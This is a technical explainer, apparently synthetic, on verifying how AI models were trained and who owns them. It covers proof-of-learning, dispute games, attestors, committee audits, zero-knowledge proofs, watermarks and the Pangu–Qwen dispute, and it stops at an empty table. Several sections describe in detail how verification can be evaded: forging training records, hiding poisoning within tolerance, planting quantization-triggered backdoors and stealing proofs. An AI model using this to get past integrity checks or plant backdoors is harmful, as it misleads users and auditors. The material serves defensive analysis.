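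Even an accurate training record doesn't show what happened before it began. The publisher could train on a benchmark's questions in secret, then declare the resulting weights as its starting point. To prevent this for a model trained from scratch, the publisher should generate the starting weights from a public random value that nobody could have known when it committed to its code and data. For a fine-tuned model, the starting weights should match the signed root of the base model. The code needs checking too, because it could contain the benchmark's answers even if the training data doesn't.

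The chain shows that the publisher committed to these checkpoints in this order, but somebody still has to check that training would produce each one from the one before it.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer logs its checkpoints and the data used between them. The verifier repeats some of the updates and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the logged ones. It chooses the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small.

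A thief can forge a training record for a stolen model by working backwards from its final weights. The thief picks random starting weights, invents a smooth series of checkpoints from there to the stolen model, then slightly alters the training examples until repeating each update gives weights close enough to the next invented checkpoint. *Binary Linear Tree Commitment-based Ownership Protection for Distributed Machine Learning* (Xie and Yu, 2024) cites a forgery that used such adversarial examples to reduce the computation and storage needed. Signing and timestamping the record doesn't stop a thief who prepared everything in advance. Drawing the starting weights and data order from later public randomness makes the forgery much harder, because the thief would have to fix the examples before knowing where the run would start.

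The distance test is also too loose. The verifier has to tolerate honest rounding differences, which grow with the number of steps it repeats, so a dishonest provider can make larger changes without being caught. *OVIG* tested such a check against a provider that pushed each update as far towards chosen wrong predictions as the check allowed. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the attack never worked when the check covered single steps, but it always worked when the check covered 2,000 steps at a time. On the image classifier ResNet-152, it worked 60% of the time even with single steps.

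Another early method tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorized the data it supposedly just saw. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that a model can pass this test even if it also learned from undeclared data. In *OVIG*'s comparison, the attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded 86% of the time against this method, the same as with no check.

### Finding the first disputed step

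If two parties run the same training job and get different results, a referee can find out who is wrong without repeating the job. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this approach for ordinary computer programs in 2013, and Verde adapts it to neural networks. The client gives the job to at least two trainers and gets the correct result if at least one of them is honest.

Suppose two trainers start from the same r₀ but report different final weights, and each has digests of 1,000 checkpoints. Their digests match up to checkpoint 617 and differ from 618 on. At first, the referee knows only that they agree at 0 and disagree at 1,000, so it repeatedly asks both for the digest in the middle of the remaining range, halving the range each time.

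| Comparison | Checkpoint | Result | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | Same | 500–1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | Different | 500–750 |
| 3 | 625 | Different | 500–625 |
| 4 | 562 | Same | 562–625 |
| 5 | 593 | Same | 593–625 |
| 6 | 609 | Same | 609–625 |
| 7 | 617 | Same | 617–625 |
| 8 | 621 | Different | 617–621 |
| 9 | 619 | Different | 617–619 |
| 10 | 618 | Different | 617–618 |

After ten comparisons, the referee knows that the trainers agree on checkpoint 617 and disagree on 618. Both trainers repeat the 100 steps in between and commit to each one, and seven more comparisons narrow the disagreement to a single step. Each trainer repeats only 0.1% of the run during the dispute.

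The binary search saves little here because all 1,000 digests fit in 32 kB. Verde logs fewer than 100 checkpoints at a time, sends all their digests at once, and then repeats this within the disputed interval. With 20 checkpoints per round, the trainers repeat less than 6% of the run in total. With 100, they repeat about 1%, but storing the checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model takes several terabytes.

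Repeating even one training step could take more computation than the referee can handle, so Verde narrows the dispute further, to a single operation, as TAO does in disputes over a host's answers. The trainers hash every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee compares the details of the first operation where their hashes differ.

- If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the model the client specified.
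- If they disagree about an input, the referee asks for an inclusion proof that the input came from the agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operation. Only the honest trainer can provide one.
- If they disagree about an output, the referee computes that one operation itself. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

If all the trainers cheat, the client accepts a wrong result, and if they all cheat in the same way, there is no dispute. Using several trainers also at least doubles the computation. This makes sense for a small fine-tuning job, but hardly anybody would train a frontier model twice. A sceptic could still use the same method on part of a published record, for example by taking checkpoint 617 from the publisher, repeating 100 steps and disputing the result.

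### Making honest trainers agree

The search works only if honest trainers get identical digests, but different chips usually round slightly differently. *Verde* presents RepOps, a library that makes every chip do the additions in the same order. On a 40 GB A100 GPU, it made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 67% slower. On the older T4 GPU, training took nearly five times as long. RepOps handles only 32-bit arithmetic and guarantees matching results only if each trainer uses a single GPU, which rules out most large training runs.

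Arun and colleagues describe another approach, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024). The trainer computes in 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits. Two chips then round to the same number unless the result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, which is rare. In decimal, for example, one chip might get 0.1234549999 and the other 0.1234550001, which round to 0.12345 and 0.12346. The trainer records which way it rounded such cases, and the checker rounds them the same way.

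The method makes training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, but each step produces 18 MB of rounding records, or 1.8 TB over 100,000 steps. The method also assumes that the errors never reach the digits it keeps, which is not guaranteed. It doesn't help with training that already uses the highest precision the chip offers, although few people train neural networks that way.

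### Replaying random steps during the run

Training Witnesses checks the training run as it happens, so nobody has to store every checkpoint or repeat the run. A program called the attestor runs on the trainer's machine and writes a signed record of every update.

1. Before the update, it records fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state and a hash of the data batch.
2. After the update, it records new fingerprints.
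3. It hashes these entries with a secret value to decide whether to check the update. In the tests it picked 1% of updates.
4. For those updates, it restores the old state, repeats the update with the declared program and compares the results.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once and names the public key for the next record.

The trainer must commit to the result before learning whether the attestor will check that update. The declared program comes from the GPU compiler, and the attestor measures the program's size, which makes it hard to hide much training data in the code.

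The attestor fingerprints the weights at every step, so fingerprinting has to be fast. It multiplies each row of the weights by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the results. Suppose a row has three weights and there is one vector, (1, 2, 2)/3. Changing only one weight always changes the product, so a cheater must change at least two to keep the product the same, for example by adding 2 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. In general, with l random vectors, any change to a row that keeps its fingerprint the same must alter at least l + 1 weights.

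Liu and Sharma trained models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, split across two GPUs, the system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. Its overhead is lowest in this setting because it can copy data while the GPUs are waiting for each other. In tests with inserted, removed or substituted data, it detected cheating almost every time once enough data had been changed to poison a model.

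Cheating that affects only a few updates has a good chance of going undetected. If the attestor checks 1% of updates, ten bad updates will all go unchecked about 90% of the time. The mathematical guarantee against changes designed to preserve the fingerprint is also much weaker than the experimental results. When the attestor checks an update, it compares fingerprints, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. With 100 vectors per row, a cheater could in theory change 101 of 2 billion weights without changing the fingerprint. At the 1% checking rate, the chance of catching that in any one update is about one in two billion. Such a small change may not be useful, and when Liu and Sharma tried to train a model to behave differently without changing its fingerprint, every attempt either changed the fingerprint or damaged the model's normal performance. But they tried this only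 on a 100-million-parameter model.

The record also includes a hash of every sequence of L consecutive tokens in the training data. Someone who suspects that a lab trained on a benchmark can hash the questions the same way and look for matches. This would miss a question reworded so that it shares no sequence of L tokens with the original.

This scheme depends on the attestor, which runs on a machine controlled by the trainer, the party suspected of cheating. Liu and Sharma hide the attestor's secrets in deliberately obscure code, a technique called white-box cryptography. They assume, without mathematical proof, that the trainer can't copy or imitate this code, or alter it without invalidating the record. A trainer who extracted the attestor's keys could sign an invented record, as could one who extracted the secret key from an attested chip. For their proofs, Liu and Sharma instead assume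 a cryptographically secure attestor, which could be built with zero-knowledge techniques but would be far slower.

The publisher can disown a record that only the attestor has signed. To prevent this, the user needs the publisher's signature on a statement that links the last record to the released root.

### Auditing sampled intervals afterwards

*OVIG* requires trust in a committee instead of a program on the trainer's machine. Before training, the customer publishes the initial model, data, rules and random seeds. The provider commits to checkpoints that divide the run into intervals, which the committee may have to repeat. Each interval starts from the checkpoint that ended the previous one. The first checkpoint must match the initial model, and the last must match the returned model.

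The committee expects small differences between chips, so it has to decide how much to allow. It compares gradients, which the optimizer uses to update the weights, because the optimizer can shrink a suspicious difference before it shows up in the weights. *OVIG* calibrated the allowed range on ten types of GPU and looked at how the differences were spread over all the checked values, since an average could hide a large change in a few of them. It detected every attack tested, even with intervals of 2,000 steps. When it reused the range for a different model setup, dataset or GPU, it falsely rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals.

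For a million steps of fine-tuning in which only 24.9 million weights change, having a five-member committee check 5% of the intervals adds only an estimated 14.3% to the computation. With intervals of 2,000 steps, the committee repeats 25 of the 500. The audit catches a provider who cheats in 50 intervals about 93% of the time, but one who cheats in a single interval only 5% of the time, so deterrence depends heavily on the penalty. *OVIG* puts the deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable at about $493 in this example. Checking only 1% of the intervals would raise it to about $2,436.

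The system doesn't keep the training data private or cover attacks on the optimizer state. It also requires most of the committee to be honest, and a $493 deposit might not deter a provider who wants to plant a backdoor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof that every update followed correctly from the committed data and starting weights would avoid these trust assumptions and keep the data private.

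Proving a training run still takes too much computation to be practical for large models. *Verde* estimates that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times the resources of running it, and cites about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system that takes just under a second per update for a 10-million-parameter network. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the 7-billion-parameter model would still need more than ten minutes per step.

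These figures come from 2024 and 2025, and the overhead of proofs is falling. FlashProve has brought it below 100 times for a language model's answers, but doesn't prove training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, proposes using dedicated hardware to prove large training runs. Liu and Sharma describe it as a formal sketch.

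| Method | Who or what has to be honest | Largest model in the tests described | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verde | At least one trainer | 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning | At least a second full run, plus slower arithmetic |
| Training Witnesses | The attestor program | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time |
| OVIG | Most of the committee | 4 billion, with a small part trained | About 14% more computation |
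| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the cryptography holds | Small networks | At least 10,000 times the computation |

Even a perfect proof of training covers only what the trainer did with the data. It can't show that the data was legally obtained or that the labels were right. The insurer's rigged audit would have passed with a valid proof.

### Crediting the workers who trained a shared model

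Suppose eight companies train the 7-billion-parameter model together. In each round, every company trains a copy on its own data and sends the new weights to a coordinator, who averages them. Once the model starts earning money, each company wants to prove that it contributed.

A signed, timestamped hash of the weights and the company's public key already shows who submitted which weights and when. Several schemes add more elaborate commitments.

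Xie and Yu use an algebraic commitment C to a worker's weights, with a binary tree that makes it efficient to open individual weights and combine many openings. The opening of a weight w at position i consists of group elements xⱼ, one for each level of the tree. The worker raises each of them to the power of a secret key θ and publishes g₂^θ as the public key. The verifier accepts if

e(C/g₁^w, g₂^θ) = ∏ e(xⱼ^θ, g₂^(aⱼ − iⱼ)),

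where e is a pairing, the aⱼ are secret numbers from the setup and the iⱼ are the binary digits of the position.

A rival can steal a proof without knowing θ. It picks any number r, raises every element of the proof to the power r, and presents (g₂^θ)^r as its own public key. Both sides of the equation are then raised to the same power, so the stolen proof still verifies. The paper argues that a thief can't steal a proof because removing θ from it would require knowing θ, but this attack doesn't remove θ. Signatures without exclusive ownership have the same weakness. A registry can stop the attack by making workers prove that they know their private keys, since the rival doesn't know θ·r, the private key for the public key it presents. A rival that has the weights doesn't need this attack, because it can make a new proof with its own key.

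The scheme proves very little about whether a worker did the training. It guarantees that a worker can't open the same position to two different weights, but a worker could commit to random numbers, or to last round's weights, and still produce valid proofs. The experiments measured how fast the commitments were on simulated weights and didn't involve any training. The efficient updates are also of limited use, because each training round changes nearly all the weights. At the fastest rate in the tests, updating a billion positions one by one would take more than eight hours. The verifier is a trusted model owner, which a decentralized setting may not have.

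A2-DIDM, a scheme for a single owner that could also cover a worker's own run, does test the training history. In Xie, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *A2-DIDM*, the owner commits to each checkpoint together with its public key. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden checkpoints pass three tests:

- The starting weights are much closer to the final weights than other random starting weights would be.
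- The starting weights look as if they came from the right random distribution, independently of each other.
- Neighbouring checkpoints are similar.

The tests are meant to catch a thief who invents a training history for a stolen model. Truly random starting weights will be too far from the final ones, and starting weights chosen to be close to the final ones may not look random. A blockchain can check the proof with the same amount of work, however long the training was.

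But the proof doesn't verify any gradient steps. It shows only that the checkpoints look like those from a training run, and a thief can try to forge checkpoints that do. For ordinary layers, the third test compares only the biases and the overall size of the weights. Flipping the sign of every weight leaves that size unchanged, so the altered checkpoint would pass even though the network would behave completely differently. The first two tests may also be avoidable. A thief could draw fresh random numbers and arrange them in the same order of size as the stolen weights. The new weights would have the right distribution and be unusually close to the stolen model. They might pass the independence test, depending on how much structure training had left in the stolen weights. The paper's only security argument against copying a model's behaviour into a new one is that the checkpoints "usually"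 fluctuate more.

*Matrix Commitment-based Ownership Verification for Distributed Machine Learning* (Xie, Gai and colleagues, 2026) presents MAMMON, which is designed for shared training. MAMMON avoids the heavy circuits of zero-knowledge proofs by standardizing the training process. It commits to each client's training history and marks the proofs with the client's private key, so that a client can claim part of the final model. The mark identifies who is claiming the history. To show that the client did the work, a verifier also has to establish that the committed weights came from training and that the client didn't get them from somebody else.

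*PoLO* (2025) puts evidence of the training run into the model's weights as a series of watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a key can reveal. It divides training into parts, and hashes the starting weights, a secret value and the owner's identity to get the first watermark and its key. The trainer adjusts the weights to learn the task and the watermark together, and starts the next part once enough of the watermark is detectable. The next watermark comes from a hash of the completed part, so the trainer can't prepare it in advance.

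A verifier can check the watermarks without repeating any training. *Training-Verifiable and Ownership-Protected Neural Networks* (Deng, 2026) reports 99% detection accuracy, with 1.5% to 10% of the verification overhead of earlier proof-of-learning. The chain of watermarks is good evidence that someone with this identity did a series of optimizations in order. It is weaker evidence that they used the promised data, since a watermark depends on the weights and not directly on the training examples. A thief could also start from a finished model's weights and add a new chain. That would take some computation, but perhaps far less than training the model, so the verifier needs separate evidence of where the run started.

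To show that they trained honestly, the companies in the eight-company example could each keep a signed training record for every round. The coordinator would sign a receipt for each set of weights it used, so that it couldn't later deny a company's part. A verifier would replay random samples of the training to check that the companies had done it. The replays work only if the companies let the verifier see the sampled data, so a hospital that can't share patient records would need attested hardware or a zero-knowledge proof instead.

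The companies would still have to agree on what a contribution is worth. Two of them might honestly run the same number of training steps, one on rare and useful data and the other on data the model had already learned. Their training records would show the same amount of work.

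## Modified copies and rival ownership claims

Suppose a host downloads the publisher's 14 GB model, trains it briefly on customer-service transcripts, rounds the weights from 16 bits to 8, and sells the result as its own. The new file's digest doesn't match the publisher's signed root. Changing even one weight in a copy would cause a mismatch, so this doesn't prove the host's claim that it trained the model independently.

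### Which digests still match after a change

Similar files don't have similar digests. If the host flips a single bit in the 14 GB file, about half the bits of the SHA-256 digest change, as they would for a completely different file.

A Merkle tree is more informative because 1,399 of its 1,400 leaves still match after a change to one weight. Two companies that trained separately would practically never produce the same 10 MB chunk of weights, so matching chunks are strong evidence of copying. A lack of matches is very weak evidence against copying, because many ordinary changes alter every chunk.

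The size of the hashed pieces also matters. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) suggests hashing each layer's weights separately for large models. These hashes don't depend on where the weights sit in the file, so they can still match after the file format changes. The table compares them with hashes of the 10 MB chunks.

| What the host does | 10 MB chunks that still match | Layer arrays that still match |
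|---|---|---|
| Changes one weight | 1,399 of 1,400 | All but one |
| Saves the same numbers in another format | Few or none | All |
| Fine-tunes some of the layers | Those from untouched layers | Those from untouched layers |
| Fine-tunes every layer | Almost none | Almost none |
| Rounds the weights to 8 bits | None | Only arrays left unrounded |
| Reorders the neurons | Few or none | Few or none |

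Reordering need not change the model's behaviour. In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) shuffled all 128 channels of a small network and adjusted the next layer to compensate. The network's raw output scores changed by at most 0.0000029. A thief can therefore have a copy that behaves like the original but shares almost no digests with it.

### Signed derivation records

An honest host can explain the mismatch by signing a statement of how it made the new file:

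derivation = (parent root, operation, settings, child root, signer's key).

The parent root leads to the publisher's signed statement, and the child root leads to the file on sale. If another company modifies the host's version, it signs another record, and a user can follow the chain of records back to the original.

Sharif's draft defines a record for quantization, the rounding of weights to fewer bits. The record contains the digest of the full-precision weights, the publisher's signature on them, the rounding method, the digest of the new file, and the name and digest of the software used. It also lists the largest error and the mean squared error for each layer. Sharif recommends rejecting a model whose errors exceed the limit for its method, because unusually large errors in one layer may mean that someone changed the weights in some way besides rounding.

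A quantized model can be unsafe even when its rounding errors are normal. Sharif cites an attack, successful 88.7% of the time, in which a model looks harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantized. If the publisher prepared the weights so that ordinary rounding would trigger the bad behaviour, a host can round them honestly and sign an accurate record. That record protects the host because the arbiter can use it to trace the model back to the weights the publisher signed.

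The draft, published in March 2026 and due to expire in October, has no equivalent record for fine-tuning or format changes. It also uses ECDSA signatures, which aren't message-bound, so the record should include the signer's public key, but the sample record gives only the issuer's name.

If the parent is public, anyone can check a quantization record by downloading the parent, running the named software and hashing the result. Some methods choose how to round by running the model on sample texts, and their records must also identify those texts. Checking a fine-tuning record takes far more work because it means repeating some of the training.

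*PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) covers the case where the parent model stays private. It describes a blockchain that pays miners to train models. The miner commits to two versions of the new model at once, using a Merkle root for the 32-bit weights and a hash for a 4-bit copy, then publishes only the 4-bit copy. Some blocks later, the chain produces a random number that selects one 10 MB leaf of the 32-bit version. The miner reveals that leaf with its inclusion proof, and the verifiers check that the leaf's weights round to those in the published copy.

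At 32 bits, the model in the running example would have 2,800 such leaves. If 28 of them were false, checking one random leaf would expose the miner 1% of the time. Orlicki concedes that one leaf is unlikely to catch a sophisticated forgery and suggests checking several. Checking 300 leaves would raise the chance to about 96%, but the miner would have to reveal more than a tenth of the private weights.

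The check also doesn't show which version came first. Many 32-bit numbers round to the same 4-bit number, so a thief who has only the 4-bit copy can invent a "full-precision original" that rounds to it and commit to both. An arbiter shouldn't treat possession of a more precise version as proof of origin.

All these records depend on the host's cooperation. A thief will leave out the parent and sign a statement with "trained" in the role field. The signature at least ties the thief to a specific claim that other evidence may later disprove.

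### Proving how much a model has changed

A host may be willing to name the parent model but want to keep its own fine-tuned weights secret. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs for this case. The publisher has committed to the base weights W₀, and the host to the fine-tuned weights W\*. The host proves that the difference W\* − W₀ stays within an agreed limit. The proofs handle each block of weights separately and cover three kinds of limit.

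The *rank* certificate suits LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune with limited computing resources. LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding a few patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers, rather than adjusting every entry freely. The rank is the smallest number of such patterns that add up to the change. A rank-8 change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs only 65,536 numbers to describe it, although it can alter all 16.8 million entries.

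To check the rank, the host treats the entries of Δ as the coefficients of a polynomial in two variables, X for the row and Y for the column. Take the change

Δ = [1 2; 3 6], which gives P(X, Y) = 1 + 2Y + 3X + 6XY = (1 + 3X)(1 + 2Y).

The polynomial factors into one product, so the matrix has rank 1. For rank r, the right side of the equation is a sum of r products. The host commits to the factors before the verifier picks a random point. At X = 2 and Y = 5, both sides equal 77. If the last entry of the matrix were 7 instead of 6, the left side would be 87 and the certificate would fail. With numbers modulo a 256-bit prime, a false claim about a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix passes with probability below 2^−243.

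The equation has to hold exactly, and rounding can prevent this. If the host adds a LoRA update to the weights and then rounds them to 16 bits, the rounding introduces a small error in almost every entry, so the total change generally no longer has low rank. The host would have to commit to the weights before rounding and document the rounding separately.

The *sparsity* certificate proves that at most k weights changed. The host commits to a list of the changed positions and the claimed changes. The verifier multiplies all the weights by random numbers and adds up the results for each model. If the host changed a weight that isn't on its list, the difference between the two sums almost certainly won't match the claimed changes. The proof hides the positions and the values.

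The *norm* certificate limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. If only two weights change, by 3 and 4, the norm is 5. The verifier gives each weight's change a random plus or minus sign, and the host proves that the signed total is below a threshold. In this example, the total would be 7, 1, −1 or −7. The verifier must choose the signs after the host commits, because a host that knew them could make a large change whose totals cancelled out.

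This third certificate doesn't work as described. With the paper's settings of 40 sets of signs and a 0.5% error rate, its formula gives a threshold of 4.4 times the permitted norm. For a large block of weights, the signed totals are roughly normally distributed, with the true norm as their standard deviation. A change with 1.5 times the permitted norm should therefore pass all 40 tests about 87% of the time, but the paper reports that only 2 of 500 such changes passed. The proof also mistakenly uses an upper bound on the chance of a large total where it needs a lower bound. Under the stated formula, a change would need nearly three times the permitted norm for the test to catch it 99.5% of the time. Averaging the squared totals would work better because it estimates the squared norm. In the small example, this average is (49 + 1 + 1 + 49)/4 = 25.

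The table gives the reported costs for one block of 16.8 million weights.

| Limit on the change | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 67 kB | 19 seconds | 0.39 ms |
| Rank of at most 8 | 2.2 kB | 29 seconds | 0.02 ms |
| At most 100 changed weights | 15 kB | 49 seconds | 0.10 ms |

A general-purpose proof of the norm limit would be only 192 bytes, but it would take about 11 hours to produce. Shang and colleagues also certified a LoRA version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 6.2 minutes on one processor core. The combined proof was 1.7 MB. The attention layers correctly passed with a rank limit of 8 and failed with a limit of 4.

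These times are too low because the prototype only simulates its polynomial commitments. Verifying a real KZG opening requires pairings, and a single pairing normally takes far longer than 0.02 ms. Even at the prototype's speed, a 7-billion-parameter model would take almost six hours on one core, though the blocks can be processed in parallel.

A valid rank or sparsity certificate is good evidence that a model was derived from the publisher's, since an independently trained model wouldn't differ from it by a rank-8 matrix. The certificate doesn't show that the model is safe, because a rank-8 change to each layer may be enough to plant a backdoor or remove the model's refusals. Shang and colleagues say that users still need to test the model's behaviour.

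### Watermarks and fingerprints committed before release

A thief won't supply a derivation record or a certificate, so the publisher needs a test that works without the thief's help. The publisher can watermark the model and later check suspected copies for the watermark. But it also has to show that it didn't invent the test after seeing the suspected copy.

*DAWN*, a 2019 scheme against copying a model by querying it, puts a watermark in the model's answers. The owner's service gives deliberately wrong answers to fewer than 0.5% of queries, which it selects using a keyed hash of each query. A copy trained on those answers learns the mistakes. Each customer gets a different set of mistakes, so the mistakes also identify the customer who copied the model.

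The judge puts the same queries to the suspected copy and counts how many wrong answers match. For a model that sorts images into 256 classes, 70 queries are enough. Even if the judge requires only a fifth of the answers to match, an unrelated model passes by chance with probability below 2^−64.

An accuser that can see the other model can look for inputs on which the two models disagree and present the other model's answers as its own watermark. DAWN tries to prevent this by requiring the owner to publish a hash of its model first, then a hash of each customer's watermark linked to that model. The judge checks this order and confirms that the owner's model doesn't itself give the watermark's wrong answers.

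The rule does not require the watermark to be older than the suspected copy. An accuser could register its model in January, study a rival's model in June, register the disagreements as a watermark in July, and pass every step. The judge should therefore accept only watermarks registered before the suspected model came out.

MeMark makes the date part of the scheme. It is for spiking neural networks, an energy-saving design in which each neuron builds up a charge and fires when the charge passes a threshold. The owner chooses a secret input and a secret list of neurons and moments. The owner then trains the network so that, on this input, each listed neuron's charge at its listed moment is above the threshold for a 1 and below it for a 0. To test a suspected copy, a verifier with access to the copy's internals feeds in the secret input and reads the bits.

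Before release, the owner computes

c = H(label ‖ K ‖ owner ‖ release ‖ H(model file)),

where K is the secret key: the input, the list and the bits. Each field is encoded with its length. The owner has an outside service timestamp c, and opens it only if there is a dispute. K contains enough randomness to act as the salt.

The paper's experiments show why the commitment is necessary. On a model without a watermark, a random 32-bit key matched 13 bits, but a claimant who inspected the model first and chose neurons and bits to fit it matched all 32.

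Riaño and colleagues embedded a different 64-bit watermark key in each of 20 copies of SpikeGPT, a language model with 215 million parameters, and counted a key as passing if at least 51 bits matched. All 20 keys passed, and they passed again after 200 steps of fine-tuning, after rounding to 8 bits, and after the loss of 90% of the weights, which ruined the model. None of 30,000 random keys passed on any copy. Reordering the neurons made all 20 keys fail, but the owner could make them readable again by comparing the neurons' behaviour with that of the released version.

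A new model trained only on the original's answers did not have the watermark. An attacker who obtained the exact weights from just before watermarking could also weaken the watermark considerably with almost no loss in performance, so the owner has to keep that version secret. These results come from spiking networks, which few people use, and may not apply to ordinary language models.

A fingerprint can work when the publisher sees only a host's answers. The publisher trains the model to respond distinctively to certain secret prompts, then sends those prompts to the host. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) uses fingerprints in a plan for open models that earn money for their owners. Ideally, such a model would work well only on queries the owner has authorized. A permission check in the code can't enforce this, because anyone who has the file can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues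 also prove that no scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized queries. Their practical version, OML 1.0, detects unauthorized use afterwards and relies on financial penalties to deter it.

When a publisher accuses a host of serving a copy of its model, it reveals the prompt it used as evidence, and the host can then block that prompt. The publisher can prepare for this by making 1,000 prompt-response pairs, salting each one and signing the Merkle root before releasing the model. In a dispute, it reveals one pair with an inclusion proof of ten digests and keeps the other 999 secret.

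### Problems with letting the earliest commitment win

Under DAWN's rule, an accused company can defend itself only by showing that it registered its own model earlier. The rule is easy to apply, but it can favor a thief who registers a stolen model before the owner does.

Suppose a contractor steals the publisher's finished weights a week before the launch and registers them the same day. If the publisher waits until the launch to register, it loses the ownership dispute because the contractor registered first. A training record timestamped throughout the run would protect the publisher, because the contractor has no comparable record.

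A thief who gets the model only after its release can add a second watermark. When Riaño and colleagues did this to their own models, the first watermark stayed intact, so both keys verified on the same file. The arbiter can then ask each side for the file it committed to. The publisher's file should contain only the publisher's watermark, while the thief's should contain both. This comparison fails if the thief fitted a key to the publisher's file instead of training a watermark into the model. The fitted key may verify on both files, and then the arbiter can identify the false claim only by the dates of the commitments.

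A genuine, correctly dated commitment can still support a false ownership claim if the test it commits to would flag many independently trained models as copies. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* showed that an accuser can build such a test from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them. Many of these inputs cause the same mistakes in independently trained models. The accuser can therefore commit to a set of them before a competitor's model exists, then cite the matching mistakes in the released model as evidence of copying. The attack worked against Amazon's Rekognition image service.

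The arbiter can guard against this by running the accuser's test on several models known to be unrelated. If they get the same result as the accused model, the test is not evidence of copying. An accuser can also cheat by registering many keys, since one may eventually match somebody's model by chance. Deposits discourage this, just as they discourage making multiple hidden commitments.

*Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception* (Li and Shen, 2025) describes the most careful procedure. It watermarks graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and social networks. The owner trains the model to estimate how well connected each of 128 secret graphs is, and each estimate gives one bit. A suspected copy has to match at least 94 of the 128 bits.

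Before release, each claimant commits to everything that could affect the result: the secret graphs and key, the method for reading the bits, the pass mark, the method for estimating false alarms, and the digest of its own model. The pass mark has to be included because a small change to it can greatly change the false-alarm rate. In one test, lowering it from 94 to 92 raised the estimated rate from 0.06 to 78 in a million.

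In a dispute, the claimants open their commitments to an independent auditor. The auditor records the digest of the disputed model and runs each test exactly as committed. Nobody may adjust a threshold, try other keys or leave out a failed test. If exactly one claimant has a valid earlier commitment and passes, the auditor may report that the watermark evidence favours that claimant. The verdict is inconclusive if nobody passes, if more than one claimant passes, if a commitment is missing, or if the result conflicts with other evidence of the model's history. Li and Shen say that an earlier timestamp is not enough, and that the auditor should also look at training records, signatures and licences.

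This procedure is much less likely to attribute a model to the wrong party, but a thief can still use it to leave ownership unresolved. If the thief adds its own watermark and commits to it before releasing the copy, both claimants pass the test, and the owner needs the training records to settle the dispute. A failed test also doesn't prove that the accused party didn't copy the model. In one version of the scheme, 300 more rounds of training cut the average score to 90 matches, below the pass mark, without making the model less accurate.

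### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing its model Pangu Pro MoE on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The two models' digests would have differed whether or not the accusation was true, since Huawei's model had about 72 billion parameters and Alibaba's about 14 billion. The group suspected "upcycling", in which a developer copies parts of a smaller network several times to build a larger one and then trains it further.

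HonestAGI measured how widely the attention weights in each layer were spread around their average. The resulting curves for the two models had a correlation of 0.927. The group argued that this pattern survives further training and that such a close match pointed to a common origin.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model. It said the architecture was its own and that it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code but said it had followed the licences and kept the copyright notices. Critics of the analysis objected that its measure also gave high correlations between models with no known connection.

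That objection is serious because networks of similar design may show similar trends from the first layer to the last, so a score of 0.927 means little without knowing how often unrelated models score as high. HonestAGI also chose its measure after both models were public. The evidence would have been much stronger if Alibaba had committed to a fingerprint before releasing Qwen, with a fixed threshold for a match and a known false-alarm rate.

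The earliest-commitment rule wouldn't have settled the dispute over whether Pangu descended from Qwen2.5, because everyone agreed that Qwen2.5 came first. Huawei couldn't have settled it with the kind of certificate Shang and colleagues propose either, since those certificates compare blocks of the same shape and prove that a change was small. To show that it had trained Pangu from scratch, Huawei would have needed a timestamped training record that began with random weights it couldn't have chosen.

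Qwen2.5-14B's licence allows modified versions, so upcycling it would have been legal if Huawei had met the licence's conditions. HonestAGI disputed Huawei's account of how it had made the model. If Huawei had signed a release statement that gave its role as "trained" and named no parent model, evidence of upcycling would have contradicted that statement.

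## How an arbiter or a court weighs a signed commitment

Suppose the user downloads `atlas` 2.0 on 3 March and finds a backdoor in July, but the publisher denies releasing that file. By then the publisher may have taken down the download page, and its signing certificate may have expired, so the user's case depends mostly on what they saved in March.

### What to keep for a dispute

The user should keep:

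- the model file exactly as downloaded and, if the commitment is salted, the salt
- the manifest, including the list of excluded files
- the signed statement and its signature
- evidence of whose key it was, such as the certificates, their revocation status on the day of the download, and copies of the publisher's announcements of the key
- the timestamp token on the signature, with the certificates needed to check it
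- the log's inclusion proof, the checkpoint it leads to and the witnesses' signatures on that checkpoint
- the names and versions of the programs that hashed the files and verified the signature
- the licence or contract, especially any agreed period for reporting a stolen key.

Apart from the model itself, this should take up a few megabytes at most. The software versions matter because different programs, or even different versions of the same program, can give different results for the same signature.

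The publisher should keep records too. If it ever has to prove that a thief used its key, it will need to show who had access to the key, what the key signed and who approved each release.

### The user's case, check by check

The arbiter can work through the evidence in this order.

| Check | What the arbiter can conclude if it succeeds | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
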